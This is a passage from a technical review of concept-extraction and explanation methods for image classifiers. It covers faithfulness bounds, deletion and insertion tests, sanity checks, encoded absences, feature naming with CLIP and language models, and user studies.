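3. Apply PCA to each group, estimate how many components it needs, and use these components as the directions of the feature.
4. Collect everything at right angles to all these features in one last feature, the orthogonal complement.

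Every activation vector then splits into one part per feature. Multiplying each part by the class weights gives contributions that, together with the bias, add up exactly to the class score. This works for any network that ends with averaging and a linear layer, including ResNets and some vision transformers.

The split is unique only if the subspaces are independent. Vielhaben and colleagues assume that no two of them share a direction, and report that this always held in their experiments, but this condition doesn't guarantee independence. For example, three different lines in a plane share no direction, yet a vector in that plane can be divided among them in many ways. With roughly 200 directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions, such dependence is unlikely to arise by accident.

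In one example, a ResNet-50 classified a photograph as a police van. Vielhaben and colleagues found features that seemed to represent windows and livery, livery alone, blue lights, a building and tyres. The two features with livery contributed most to the class score. Only the orthogonal complement, which mainly covered the background, contributed negatively.

When a feature is a single direction, the heat map of its strength is proportional to the map of its contribution to the class score. A subspace has no single class weight, because some of its directions may raise the score while others lower it, so its two maps can look quite different. For MCD's features, which are subspaces, the correlation between strength and positive contribution averaged only 0.45. For example, a police van's livery may not raise the van's class score everywhere the feature is strong.

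### A completeness score from the class weights

Since the contributions always add up, Vielhaben and colleagues need another way to tell whether the named features explain much or the complement does most of the work. They use the share of the class weights that lies within the features:

η = 1 − ‖v⊥‖² / ‖v‖²,

where v⊥ is the part of the class weights v that lies in the orthogonal complement. They add features until η reaches 0.5. On a ResNet-50 with updated training, this took an average of 4.8 subspaces per class, compared with 146.7 directions from PCA.

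This makes MCD's explanations about 30 times shorter, counted by features. But each subspace had 44.2 directions on average, so the 4.8 subspaces contained over 200 directions, more than PCA needed. MCD puts the directions into fewer groups, which helps only if people can recognise what the directions in each group have in common.

The score η also doesn't depend on which activations occur in the images. In the fur and grass example, the two factors reproduce all four patches and the full score of 3.5, so the complement contributes nothing. But the complement contains 57% of the squared length of the class weights (1,−1,2), so η is only 0.43. An analyst relying on η would look for more features even though the two factors already explain these patches fully. For real networks, a low η may partly reflect weights on patterns that rarely occur.

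η also depends on how the network was trained. With five features for the class "beach wagon", η was 0.89 for a ResNet-50 with its original weights and 0.49 for one trained with an improved procedure. Vielhaben and colleagues interpret the lower value as a sign that the second network has a richer feature space. One network may therefore need more features than another with the same architecture.

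### What the 2026 framework guarantees

Kůr and colleagues bring these strands together by treating every extraction method as an encoder and a decoder, like those of a sparse autoencoder. They then connect four errors:

- The reconstruction error is the difference between the original and the reconstructed activations.
- The fidelity error is the difference between the network's output and its output from the reconstructed activations.
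- The additivity error is the difference between that reconstructed output and the sum of the contributions.
- The attribution error is the difference between the network's original output and the sum of the contributions.

In each case, the sum includes a baseline, the output when all features are zero. The attribution error can't exceed the fidelity error plus the additivity error. Fidelity error arises when the features miss part of the prediction, and additivity error arises when the contributions don't fully account for what the features contain.

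| Guarantee | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Exact reconstruction gives the same output | None about the output part |
| Fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error | A change in the activations never changes the output by more than L times its size |
| Contributions add up exactly to the reconstructed output | The decoder and the output part are both linear, apart from constants |
| Contributions add up exactly to the original output | The same, and the reconstruction is exact |
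| Additivity error ≤ M × √E[(strengths' length)⁴] | The slope of the output never changes faster than M |

For ICE, L is the length of the class weights divided by the square root of the number of positions, or √6/2 = 1.22 in the example. Keeping only the fur factor would give a reconstruction error of √20 = 4.47 and a bound of 5.48 on the fidelity error. The actual fidelity error would be 2.5, the contribution of the missing grass. The bound holds, but it gives little assurance because it is larger than the class score of 3.5.

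The bound is similarly loose in tests on a ResNet-50. Kůr and colleagues extracted 5, 25 or 50 features with five methods, fitting them on half of 25,000 ImageNet images and measuring the errors on the other half. The fidelity error was about a tenth of its bound after the last block of layers and about a quarter after averaging over positions. The gap arises mainly because the bound covers the worst case, in which the reconstruction errors lie in the directions that affect the output most. In practice they mostly lie in other directions, which helps explain why poor reconstructions can preserve a prediction.

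Kůr and colleagues also define how complete the information in the features is, using the smallest error that any function of the features' strengths could make in recovering the network's output. This definition is generous because, if no two images in a finite dataset have exactly the same strengths, a function could look up the right output for each image and make no error. When they trained new output parts and tested them on unseen images, the error fell by at most about 9%, so the original output part already uses the features nearly as well as the alternatives they tried.

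The guarantees for linear output parts are the most useful in practice. With all four linear decoders, including those from PCA, NMF and a sparse autoencoder, three methods gave the same contributions up to rounding: adding a feature to nothing, removing it, and multiplying its strength by the derivative. The guarantees apply to class scores, not to the probabilities after the softmax. They also limit the root mean square error over a set of images, not the error for each image. A root mean square error of 0.5 over 10,000 images could include an error of 50 for one of them, so someone explaining a single photograph should calculate its residual directly.

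The bound is too loose to help in non-linear cases. With a non-linear decoder, the attribution error never exceeded 0.4% of its bound. The assumption about the slope is also a problem for CNNs, because the slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1. The decoder in this test contained a ReLU, and Kůr and colleagues estimated M by sampling. Of the three ways to calculate contributions, derivative × strength came closest to additivity, with errors between 0.06 and 0.25. Removing one feature at a time gave errors between 0.87 and 4.46.

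## Testing whether the explanation matches the network

An explanation built from extracted features can look convincing and still be wrong about the network. Researchers check it in three ways. They compare the output computed from the features with the network's original output, remove important features to see whether the output changes, and repeat the extraction to see whether it produces the same features. An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail the others.

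### Random importance scores with full marks

The fidelity test that Zhang and colleagues used for ICE depends on the features but not on their importance scores, which are what most readers look at. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) shows why this matters, using a ResNet-50 that classifies photographs of objects. Kumar and Ahuja started with the network's own class weights as a perfect explanation, then replaced the importance scores with random numbers, and finally replaced the features as well. A good test should give worse results at each step. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the output computed in each test had the same top class as the network's output.

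| Test | Perfect explanation | Random importance | Random importance and features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE's reconstruction | 100 | 100 | 3.3 |
| Reconstruction by a trained decoder | 9.0 | 9.0 | 97.6 |
| Sum of importance × strength | 100 | 97.5 | 1.3 |

The decoder comes from ConceptSHAP and has about a million learned parameters, so it can predict the right class even from random features. With a different training objective, it scored about 6% regardless of the explanation.

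Kumar and Ahuja propose the test in the last row, which multiplies each feature's strength by its importance and adds up the results, as a reader might. They also compare the probabilities of all classes, using a distance that is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. With random importance scores, the top class was nearly always right, but this distance was 0.86.

They then applied the test to existing methods, with five features per class. A sparse autoencoder did best, at 0.195. The two methods whose features are subspaces, by Grobrügge and colleagues and by Vielhaben and colleagues, scored 0.384 and 0.426. ICE scored 0.628. CRAFT scored 0.878, about the same as a completely random explanation (0.883). Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful.

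This verdict seems too harsh for CRAFT, which got the top class right for 90.6% of the images. CRAFT's importance scores are shares of variance, so they can't be expected to add up to the class scores, and CRAFT doesn't claim that they do.

The test also applies each class's features to images of every other class. Kumar and Ahuja give this as a main reason for the errors, since most of the methods extract features from images of one class only. Performance across classes matters for explaining why the network preferred one class to another, but much less for explaining what contributed to a single class score.

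### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test removes features one at a time, starting with the most important, and records the class score or accuracy after each step. If the ranking is right, the score or accuracy falls steeply. An insertion test starts with no features and adds the most important first, so the score or accuracy should rise steeply. The area under the resulting curve summarises each test in one number.

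ACE removes a feature from the pixels by painting its segments grey, while Vielhaben and colleagues fill the gap with plausible content. CRAFT instead removes the feature from the activations, by setting its strength to zero.

In the fur and grass example, fur contributes 1 to the class score and grass contributes 2.5. Removing grass first lowers the score from 3.5 to 1 and then to 0. If the curve is scaled to start at 1, the area under it is 0.39, compared with 0.61 for removing fur first. Inserting grass first also gives 0.61. When the output part is linear, the insertion and deletion areas for the same ranking always add up to 1, so the second curve adds no information.

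The two curves can disagree when features can replace one another. Suppose either of two features is enough for full confidence. Deletion gives the values 1, 1, 0 and insertion gives 0, 1, 1, so both areas are 0.75. That area is good for insertion but bad for deletion, although both use the same ranking.

*FACE* runs both tests on the activations of a ResNet-34 and records accuracy. It reports the area above the deletion curve, so higher scores are better on both tests.

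| Dataset | Insertion: ICE / CRAFT / FACE | Deletion: ICE / CRAFT / FACE |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.908 / 0.932 / 0.969 | 0.484 / 0.752 / 0.891 |
| COCO | 0.883 / 0.861 / 0.971 | 0.632 / 0.691 / 0.894 |
| CelebA | 0.910 / 0.953 / 0.971 | 0.365 / 0.604 / 0.635 |

FACE performs best throughout, but on CelebA its lead over CRAFT is smaller than the variation between CRAFT's runs. FACE also chooses its features partly by how well the output part performs on them, and both tests depend on that performance.

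The lower deletion scores on CelebA may reflect the test more than the features. Bhusal and colleagues suggest that removing features disrupts the predictions less when there are only four classes. Also, once every strength is zero, the output part receives the same input for every photograph and always predicts the same class. That prediction is correct for one of the four classes, so the average accuracy over the classes can't fall below 25%.

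### The bird-shaped hole

Boubekki and colleagues found a stranger problem with pixel deletion curves using Neuro-Activated Superpixels. Their version of the test hides the least important regions first, so a good ranking keeps the class score high for as long as possible. They tested existing saliency methods and also built an order for hiding regions step by step, making the area under the curve as large as they could.

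For one photograph of a bird, this search hid the bird first, although all five saliency methods had picked some part of it as the most important region. Hiding the bird left a bird-shaped hole in the background, and the network still recognised the class from the hole's outline. In the other two photographs shown, the search hid the main object last, as one would expect.

The order that the search found for the bird ranks it as the least relevant thing in the picture, so a method that correctly marks the bird as relevant could do worse on the test than one that doesn't. Hiding the most important regions first doesn't solve this. With a correct ranking, the bird would be hidden first, but the outline would keep the score high, so the ranking would get a worse test result.

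So a larger area under the curve isn't enough to show that one ranking is more faithful than another. The problem is worst for regions that follow an object's outline closely.

Boubekki and colleagues also ran the search on 1,000 STL-10 images with a ResNet18. The average area was 91.1% with their superpixels and 87.8% with SLIC, at least ten points above any saliency method. They see the similar results from such different superpixels as another reason to doubt the measure. This argument is weaker than the one from the bird example, because two different ways of dividing an image could both be adequate. The standard deviations were 52.6 and 41.0 points, so the area for a single photograph can be far from the average.

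However, ordinary saliency methods don't search for the best order, so they are unlikely to exploit such holes systematically. The bird example shows that the measure can reward a wrong ranking, but it doesn't show that published comparisons have usually done so. An analyst can look at the half-hidden images to see whether the outline reveals the object.

Kumar and Ahuja also reject deletion in the activations, partly because it can produce activations unlike those of any real image. This objection is weak at the last layer of a ResNet, where the output part is linear.

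Their other objection, which applies even there, is that setting a feature's strength to zero may not remove everything its name suggests. If NMF returns the factors "fur" and "fur and grass together", removing the first leaves some fur in the second. The curve then correctly measures the effect of the factor but underestimates the effect of fur.

### Repeating the extraction

To compare two runs, researchers usually pair each feature from one run with a feature from the other to maximize total similarity, then average the cosine similarity of the pairs. *Cluster Paths* (2025) does this for CRAFT with two random starts per setting. It scales the results so that the least stable setting scores 0 and the most stable scores 1. The scores therefore show which settings are more stable, but not how stable any of them is.

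A high average cosine can also hide a change in the explanation. Suppose one run returns fur (2,1,0) and grass (0,1,3), and the other returns fur and a mixture of the two (2,2,3). The fur factors match perfectly and the other two have a cosine of 0.84, so the average is 0.92. But the two solutions divide the class score differently and can rank the features differently. Non-negative factors also tend to have a high cosine because it can't be negative. Two long lists of random numbers between 0 and 1, for example, have a cosine of about 0.75.

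Both the features and their importance scores can vary from run to run. *FACE* repeats the whole evaluation five times and measures how far importance is concentrated in a few features, where 0 means that all features are equally important and values near 1 mean that a few dominate. For ICE on MobileNetV2 and ImageNet, this measure averaged 0.605, with a standard deviation of 0.149, so a reader could get a clear ranking from one run and a much flatter one from the next. The value for FACE was 0.947 ± 0.001.

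Part of this difference probably comes from FACE's non-random starting values. They make the result easier to reproduce, but they may just lead every run to the same solution when other good ones exist. A stable score also doesn't prove that the features are the same, since different features can score equally well.

Scores also vary with the number of features, and the pattern differs between tests. On ImageNet and COCO, FACE's insertion and deletion scores rose sharply between 5 and 25 features and then levelled off. On Kumar and Ahuja's test, ICE and CRAFT barely improved or got worse with more features, while the sparse autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated. Only the two subspace methods improved steadily before levelling off.

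Their ranking also depended on the number of features. Grobrügge and colleagues had claimed an advantage for their version based on a deletion test. With few features, it was more faithful than the version by Vielhaben and colleagues, but with many it was less faithful. A comparison at a single number of features can easily miss such a reversal.

### Randomising the network

If an explanation depends on what a network has learned, it should change when random numbers replace the learned weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tested this by randomising the weights all at once, cumulatively layer by layer, or in one layer alone. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) randomised only the last layer and compared the rankings before and after. The correlation was 0.11 for SHAP and 0.49 for hiding one part at a time, so SHAP's rankings changed more.

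*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) points out that noisy explanations can do well on this test simply because noise makes any two explanations differ. Randomising the layers nearest the output also leaves the earlier layers intact, and some properties of the activations change little, so an accurate explanation should stay somewhat similar to the original.

This reply is especially relevant to extracted features, because NMF on the backbone's activations returns exactly the same factors and heat maps if someone randomises only the output part. It should, since the backbone hasn't changed. The contributions should change, because they depend on the class weights. Testing the features themselves requires randomising the backbone. Bakken and colleagues did this and found that random weights gave a completely different picture.

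*Feature Accentuation* (2024) applies the test to a method that alters a photograph to strengthen a chosen feature or class. With the trained network, the method made a photograph of a junco, a small bird, look more like the chosen bird species. As more layers were randomized, it changed the photograph towards seemingly random targets, and eventually it stopped changing the image.

*Sparks of Explainability* examines whether measures of faithfulness change when a network gets worse. Fel added noise to between 5% and 30% of the layers of ResNet-50s, or trained them with between 5% and 30% of the labels wrong. One measure for saliency maps removes random parts of the image and correlates the effect with the importance the map gives them. It hardly changed. Fel says that it fails the check, but that this is reasonable because an explanation of a bad network can still be faithful. Two other measures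 fell. One measures how similar the explanations are between networks trained on different images, and the other measures whether the explanations differ more when the networks disagree. These two measures help to distinguish an accurate explanation from evidence that the network has learned something general.

### What altered images can change

Small changes to an image, often invisible to people, can make a CNN predict the wrong class. Mikriukov and colleagues studied how such changes affect extracted features, using five CNNs and photographs of vehicles, animals and fruit. The activations of the altered images differed more from those of the originals with each layer. In the last layers of ResNet50 and MobileNet, the cosine similarity between the two sets of activations fell to almost 0.2 for the strongest methods of altering images.

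In one example, a ResNet18 classified altered images of fire trucks as taxis. NMF now returned a feature that the researchers couldn't interpret, the heat map for the windshield covered different areas, and the feature that had been most important dropped to third. The weakest changes replaced fewer features but still shifted the order of importance.

The network's prediction had changed, and a faithful explanation should change with it, so this doesn't mean that the explanation failed. Mikriukov and colleagues also found good evidence that directions in activation space affect predictions. They factorized the difference between the original and altered activations into three parts. In the cases they show, moving the activations along one or two of these parts was enough to make the target class more likely and the original class less likely. The directions were similar across different methods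 of altering the images when the target class was the same.

It is more worrying when an explanation changes while the network and its predictions stay the same. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (Brown and Kvinge, 2021) demonstrates this with concept activation vectors, which need example images of a concept. Small changes to these images made corgis appear important for recognising honeycombs in an InceptionV1, and scales much less important for recognising snakes. The effect varied with the class and the layer. Some altered images also misled the explanations of other networks. Images altered using InceptionV1 made stripes no longer seem to matter for recognising zebras in a MobileNetV2 and a vision transformer.

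Brown and Kvinge repeated the calculation with 70 different sets of comparison images, and the misleading result was still statistically solid. So repeating the calculation can't reveal a problem with images used in every run.

They didn't test extraction without labels. It needs no examples of a named concept, so this weakness doesn't directly apply. NMF and clustering often use hundreds of images, which should also limit the influence of a few images. But the analyst still chooses the images, so repeating the extraction with images from a separate source would be a sensible check.

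### Evidence from what is missing

A network may call a dog an Irish setter partly because the dog lacks a spaniel's snout. Hiding parts of the photograph can't show this, because there is no spaniel's snout to hide. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, call this an encoded absence, meaning that adding a concept to the image lowers a neuron's activation. A network can do this by combining a negative weight on the neuron for the snout with a positive input from something else, such as red fur. The activation is then highest when there is red fur and no snout.

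Most methods for extracting features look for patterns with high activations, so they would show only the fur. ReLU makes this worse by setting negative values to zero, so a strongly suppressed neuron looks the same as one that received no relevant input.

Hesse and colleagues tested how common such neurons are in networks trained on ImageNet. For each channel in the last layer of the backbone, they took the 100 images with the highest activations and pasted a small patch into a random corner of each. Some patches were random, and others came from images that had produced very high or very low values in that channel. The table shows the average activation.

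| Patch | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| Most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 |

The random patches serve as a control, because any pasted square makes an image look unusual. They lowered the activations only slightly, so the much larger drop with the least activating patches must come mainly from what those patches show. In three examples from ResNet-50, parts of similar classes suppressed channels that responded to one class. A channel important for Border Collies had low values for Leonbergers, another breed of dog. These are selected examples, and the researchers don't claim to explain how the whole network uses such evidence.

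An explanation by contributions can also miss the effect of an absent feature. Suppose "spaniel snout" is an extracted feature with a class weight of −4 for Irish setters. In a photograph of a setter its strength is 0, so its contribution is 0 too. This is correct relative to activations of zero. But if the feature's strength in the average dog photograph is 0.5, the missing snout raises the setter score by 2 relative to that average. Comparing with an average image or a competing class can therefore reveal the absence if the feature is in the dictionary. Methods that extract features only from photographs of setters would probably never find this feature.

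Hesse and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is to search for the images or patches that give a neuron its lowest value before the ReLU. The second is to calculate the attributions for "Irish setter" on photographs of other classes, where a spaniel's snout can have a negative attribution. The second method takes more computation, but an analyst can use the first to choose which images to examine with it. The researchers experimented on single neurons, but they say the idea can be extended to other directions in activation space.

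Hesse and colleagues also show that overlooking absences can have practical consequences. They trained networks on images of skin lesions in which every benign case, and no malignant one, had a coloured patch beside it. An existing remedy penalises the network for using the patch as evidence for "benign". They added a penalty for using it as evidence against "malignant". The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the two classes except in the last column.

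| Training | No patches | Patches only on malignant cases | Malignant cases with patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 51 | 2 | 0 |
| Penalty for presence | 77 | 41 | 17 |
| Penalty for presence and absence | 81 | 59 | 43 |

With the existing penalty, the network looked largely corrected on images without patches, but it still missed most malignant lesions with a patch. It had apparently learned to treat a missing patch as a sign of malignancy. Adding the second penalty raised accuracy on images without patches to that of a network trained on unbiased data. Hesse and colleagues conclude that they had removed the bias, but some of it seems to have remained, since the network still missed more than half of the malignant lesions with patches (last column).

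## Naming the features and testing whether they help people

An extracted feature has no name, so even if it passes every test on the network, someone still has to work out what it represents before the explanation makes sense. Some methods show images in which the feature is strong and leave the interpretation to the reader. Others use an outside model to describe the feature in words.

### Showing examples

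ICE illustrates a feature with the images in which its average strength is highest. Zhang and colleagues rescale each heat map to run from 0 to 1 and highlight the area above 0.5. This needs no outside model, but readers have to name the feature themselves and may not agree on a name.

Ghorbani and colleagues tested ACE's clusters with 30 people. Each question showed four segments from one cluster and four random segments from images of the same class, and participants picked the more meaningful set. They picked the cluster 95.6% of the time. They then described their choice in one word. On average, 56% used the most common word or a synonym, and 77% used one of the two most common words.

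For one set of segments, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". Both descriptions fit the pictures, but a network that relies on faces should have trouble when a person turns away, while one that relies on people in general should not. More examples of the same kind wouldn't show which description is right, because every face belongs to a person.

### Learning names from labelled images

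Yang, Kim and Joo (2022), in *Explaining Deep Convolutional Neural Networks via Latent Visual-Semantic Filter Attention*, attach words to single channels with a method called LaViSE. They train a small network, the explainer, on a reference dataset in which people have labelled the objects and, in most cases, marked where they are. For each object, the explainer receives the CNN's activations at the object's location and turns them into a vector v. Training pulls v towards the embedding of the correct word by minimising

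Σ max(0, 1 − t·v + c·v),

where t is the embedding of the correct word, c is the embedding of a wrong one, and the sum runs over all the wrong words. The embeddings cover 400,000 words and come from a model that learned them from text.

LaViSE names a channel by running the explainer on each of the images in which the channel is strongest and keeping the words that recur. Because related words have similar embeddings, the name can be a word that nobody used as a label. For example, LaViSE may name a channel "stadium" even if the reference dataset has the label "football" but not "stadium". The names therefore depend on outside knowledge from both the labels and the word embeddings.

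The explainer worked very poorly when Yang and colleagues gave it only the activations of the target channel, the one they wanted to name. They now include all channels and weight each one by how closely its map resembles the target channel's. The name therefore describes what the network represents wherever the target channel is active, which may include things that don't affect that channel.

At least three crowdworkers judged the words for each channel against 15 images with highlighted regions. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the first word was right for 46% of the channels in the last block and 26% in the block before, compared with 24% and 20% for Network Dissection.

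In one comparison, the researchers used a baseline that gave the explainer the activations of the whole image, so the channel determined only which images it received. On a ResNet-18 trained on COCO, the raters accepted 66% of the baseline's names and 70% of LaViSE's. A name can evidently seem right because it fits the photographs, whatever the channel does. A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet provides much stronger evidence for LaViSE, with raters accepting 2% of the baseline's names and 44% of LaViSE's.

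Yang and colleagues also applied LaViSE to a network with random weights. The top five words covered only 0.9% of the labels that matched a channel's active regions, compared with 22.6% for the trained network. So the explainer's ability to produce fitting names depends on what the CNN has learned.

### Starting with a list of words

More recent methods use CLIP, a model that converts images and text into embeddings so that they can be compared directly. *CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025) attaches a branch to the CNN. The branch takes averaged activations from several depths and learns to reproduce CLIP's embedding of the same image. The similarity between the branch's output and CLIP's embedding of "a photo of fish" is then the image's score for "fish".

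The gradient of this score gives every channel a weight, and the weighted sum of the channel maps is the heat map for "fish". To measure how much "fish" contributes to a prediction, Kuroki and Yamasaki take the channels that matter most to the word, replace them one at a time with an average value, and record how far the probability of the class falls.

The analyst supplies the words, and CLIP connects them to images. The method then finds a combination of channels for each word, whereas the usual approach is to find a word for each extracted feature. The method returns a combination even for a word that is irrelevant to the classifier, so only the contribution shows whether the classifier uses what the word describes.

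The researchers compared the heat maps with outlined objects, parts, colours and materials, using a score of 0 for random regions and 1 for ideal ones. On ResNet-50, CE-FAM averaged 0.361, compared with 0.334 for CLIP-Dissect, which assigns words to single channels. CE-FAM scored above 0.5 in 24.7% of cases, and CLIP-Dissect did so in 19.9%.

Even these modest figures are optimistic, because the researchers used the outlines to pick the best of up to four candidate maps for each word. When they used each method's own first choice, the shares fell to 14.9% and 10.5%, so most of the heat maps are a poor guide to where the named thing is. There are no correct answers to compare the contributions with, and Kuroki and Yamasaki show only examples of them.

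### Fixing the names before factorizing

Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, combine a list of words with matrix factorization. Their method, Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), handles one class at a time:

1. A language model proposes short phrases for the class, such as "pointy ears" and "green eyes" for a cat. Filters remove generic terms, near-duplicates and phrases that contain the class name, and 25 phrases remain.
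2. For each position of a 7 × 7 grid, the method draws a small red circle on a copy of the image and uses CLIP to compare the copy with every phrase. This gives one map per phrase.
3. These maps become the matrix H in A ≈ HW, and the method solves only for W, the factors.
4. For a new image, it keeps W and finds the non-negative amounts that best reproduce the activations.

Gildenblat and Hadar fixed W to keep factors comparable between images, whereas LAD fixes H to tie each factor to a phrase. Fixing H also avoids the local minima of ordinary NMF. Fitting a class takes 0.03 seconds, compared with 2.6 seconds for FACE, although preparing the phrases and maps takes much longer.

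The language model supplies the candidate names, and CLIP determines where they apply in the images used for fitting. Akash and colleagues argue that the classifier still determines which names are kept, since phrases that don't fit its activations get little weight.

They tested the factors by insertion and deletion on a ResNet34 and 500 ImageNet classes. Higher scores are better in both tests.

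| Method | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| LAD | 0.973 | 0.902 |
| Same activations, H learned too | 0.942 | 0.507 |
| FACE | 0.952 | 0.939 |
| CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 |
| ICE | 0.907 | 0.545 |

Fixing H clearly helps with deletion, and Akash and colleagues conclude that the language anchor steers the factors towards directions that matter to the classifier. But the scores don't measure whether the names are correct. Suppose someone swapped the two maps in the fur and grass example, so that "fur" marked the grass. The algorithm would return the same two factors with their names exchanged, so the reconstruction, the insertion score and the deletion score would stay the same.

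Akash and colleagues don't report a comparison with maps for unsuitable phrases, which would show whether the gain comes from the meaning of the words or just from keeping H fixed. They also don't report a study of whether people think the names fit. In their example photographs of electric guitars, the factor "maple neck" stays on the neck of the guitar, while FACE's leading factor moves from one part to another.

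In other examples, the names don't fit. On a vision transformer, the factor named "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head. On photographs of skin lesions, most named factors were strong around the lesion's border but not in its interior, which contains much of the diagnostic detail. The deletion score was only 0.418, compared with 0.954 for photographs of retinas. Akash and colleagues advise against reading these explanations as complete clinical reasoning.

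The percentages that LAD displays beside the names can also be misread, because they are each factor's share of the reconstructed activations, not of the class score. For the four fur and grass patches in the earlier example, LAD would show 55% for fur and 45% for grass, although grass contributes 71% of the class score.

### Letting a language model write the explanation

*LLEXICORP* (Kůr, Bajger and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model, GPT-4o, to name the features and explain their role. It starts with the five channels of a VGG16 that contributed most to a prediction, according to the method that Achtibat and colleagues used for the flicker. For each channel, GPT-4o receives six example images with the relevant areas highlighted and describes the pattern they share. It then receives the photograph, the channel's heat map and the predicted class, and explains how the pattern relates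 to the photograph and the class. Finally, it summarises the five explanations without access to the images.

For a lizard that the network classified as an American chameleon, the summary lists "lizards" at 40.62%, elongated shapes at 21.35%, green leaves or stems at 21.29%, scaly texture at 8.60% and round openings at 8.14%. These numbers add up to 100%, so they are shares of the five channels' combined contribution. A reader could easily mistake them for shares of the whole prediction.

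GPT-4o uses outside knowledge both to name a pattern and to explain why it matters. The explanation is riskier than the name. One channel's examples showed matchsticks, pipes and other parallel rods, and in a photograph of a cheeseburger the channel activated strongly over the French fries. GPT-4o wrote that the network had recognised the fries, which often come with cheeseburgers. The channel may respond to any parallel rods, however reasonable this explanation sounds.

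The prompt encourages such explanations because it instructs GPT-4o to look for real-life associations even if the named pattern isn't in the image. The prompt also lets GPT-4o answer that a feature is unrelated to the class, but a language model can probably use common associations to find a reason for most matches.

### Matching features to examples

A more objective way to test whether people understand a feature is to ask them to recognise it in a new image. Zhang and colleagues did this with 157 people on a crowdsourcing platform. Each question showed a photograph with one feature highlighted and five sets of example images, each for a different feature of the same class. Participants chose the set that matched the highlighted feature. Each person saw features from only one extraction method and one network, and answered five practice questions followed by 15 real ones. The table gives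 the percentage of correct answers; guessing would give 20%.

| Network and images | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4 | 66.3 | 37.8 |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6 | 44.8 | 40.0 |
| ResNet50, birds | 81.1 | 78.6 | 57.0 |

NMF beat PCA in all three settings (p < 0.001), although PCA had reproduced the network's output best. NMF did significantly better than clustering only for Inception-V3 (p = 0.019); the p-values for the other two settings were 0.159 and 1.00. Zhang and colleagues used k-means clustering of the activation vectors as a substitute for ACE, so the comparison doesn't cover ACE's own segments.

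The study had about 17 people per group, and Zhang and colleagues left out anyone who scored below 20%. Someone who guessed every answer would have about a 40% chance of being left out. Excluding low scorers probably raised the averages, most of all for the features that people found hardest.

For ResNet50 on ImageNet, participants who saw PCA features got 37.8% right but reported 78.3% confidence, while those who saw NMF features got 74.4% right and reported 77.7% confidence. Confidence didn't differ significantly for Inception-V3 either. People were less confident about PCA than about NMF only with the birds. Ratings of how well people understood the explanations didn't differ significantly in any setting, so people can feel that they understand a feature when they don't.

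Participants also described each feature in one or two words, and the researchers measured how similar the descriptions were. Descriptions of NMF features were always the most similar or tied for most similar, but the differences were significant only for the birds, where NMF and clustering both scored 0.70 and PCA scored 0.59.

The matching task is a better test than asking for opinions, but it favours a good result because each photograph came from the 10% in which the feature was strongest. A real explanation often includes weaker features. The task also tests whether people recognise a feature, not whether they can predict what the network will do. The odd-one-out tests for ACE and CRAFT don't test prediction either, nor does the study in which 38 people ranked FaCT's features by consistency.

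### What ratings can show

Cafagna and colleagues asked 14 AI researchers from their own network, 12 of them doctoral students, to rate whole explanations. They chose researchers because they doubted that crowdworkers could judge an explanation separately from the model's answer. Each researcher saw 40 photographs, each with a question, OFA's answer and a map of Shapley values. Half the maps used regions from NMF factors and half used square superpixels, and each person saw each photograph with only one kind of map.

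The participants rated how much they agreed that the map was detailed enough, covered everything relevant and made them feel they understood the decision. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 (total agreement) to 5 (total disagreement).

| Quality | Factor regions | Square superpixels |
|---|---|---|
| Detail | 2.18 | 2.46 |
| Satisfaction | 2.32 | 2.51 |
| Completeness | 2.50 | 2.48 |

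The factor regions were rated slightly better on detail and satisfaction, and the two were practically equal on completeness. Cafagna and colleagues conclude that people consistently perceived the factor regions as better. That conclusion is too strong, because the standard deviations were about 1.4 points, every median was 2, and the results include no significance test for the differences. Each kind of map received about 280 ratings per quality, but these came from the same 14 people, so they aren't independent.

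Agreement between the raters was also low, at 0.23 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Some participants said that inaccurate answers from OFA had influenced them. The ratings had almost no correlation with how closely OFA's answers matched reference captions, but inaccurate answers could still have affected individual ratings.

The advantage in detail is unsurprising. Factor regions have finer outlines than a dozen large squares, and their colours vary with the strength of the feature, so the map would look more detailed even if the attributions were wrong.

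The average ratings were only slightly worse for the few photographs in which the two kinds of map disagreed, even though at least one map in each of these pairs was probably misleading. Nobody saw both maps, so the participants could not notice the conflict. Ghorbani and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who received identical explanations confidently drew opposite conclusions from them.

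LLEXICORP's 2025 questionnaire has the same limitation. Kůr and colleagues showed 21 volunteers the results for eight randomly chosen ImageNet photographs. The volunteers agreed in 78% of cases that the name described a pattern shared by the example images, but in only 61% that it identified the highlighted area in the photograph. They found 65% of the explanations useful.

Volunteers called the explanation useful in 92% of responses for the most important channel and 56–58% for the other four, so a shorter explanation might work better. They found 75% of the summaries helpful, but were evenly split on whether a summary was more helpful than the separate descriptions (33% agreed and 33% disagreed).

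Kůr and colleagues describe these results as promising for building trust. But the questionnaire had no comparison group and no wrong explanations, so it can't show whether people would trust a false explanation just as much. A few explanations with shuffled names would have been an easy way to test this.

### Finding shortcuts

A network takes a shortcut when it relies on something that merely accompanies a class in the training images, such as a watermark. Extraction without labels seems well suited to finding shortcuts, because nobody has to suspect a particular one in advance.

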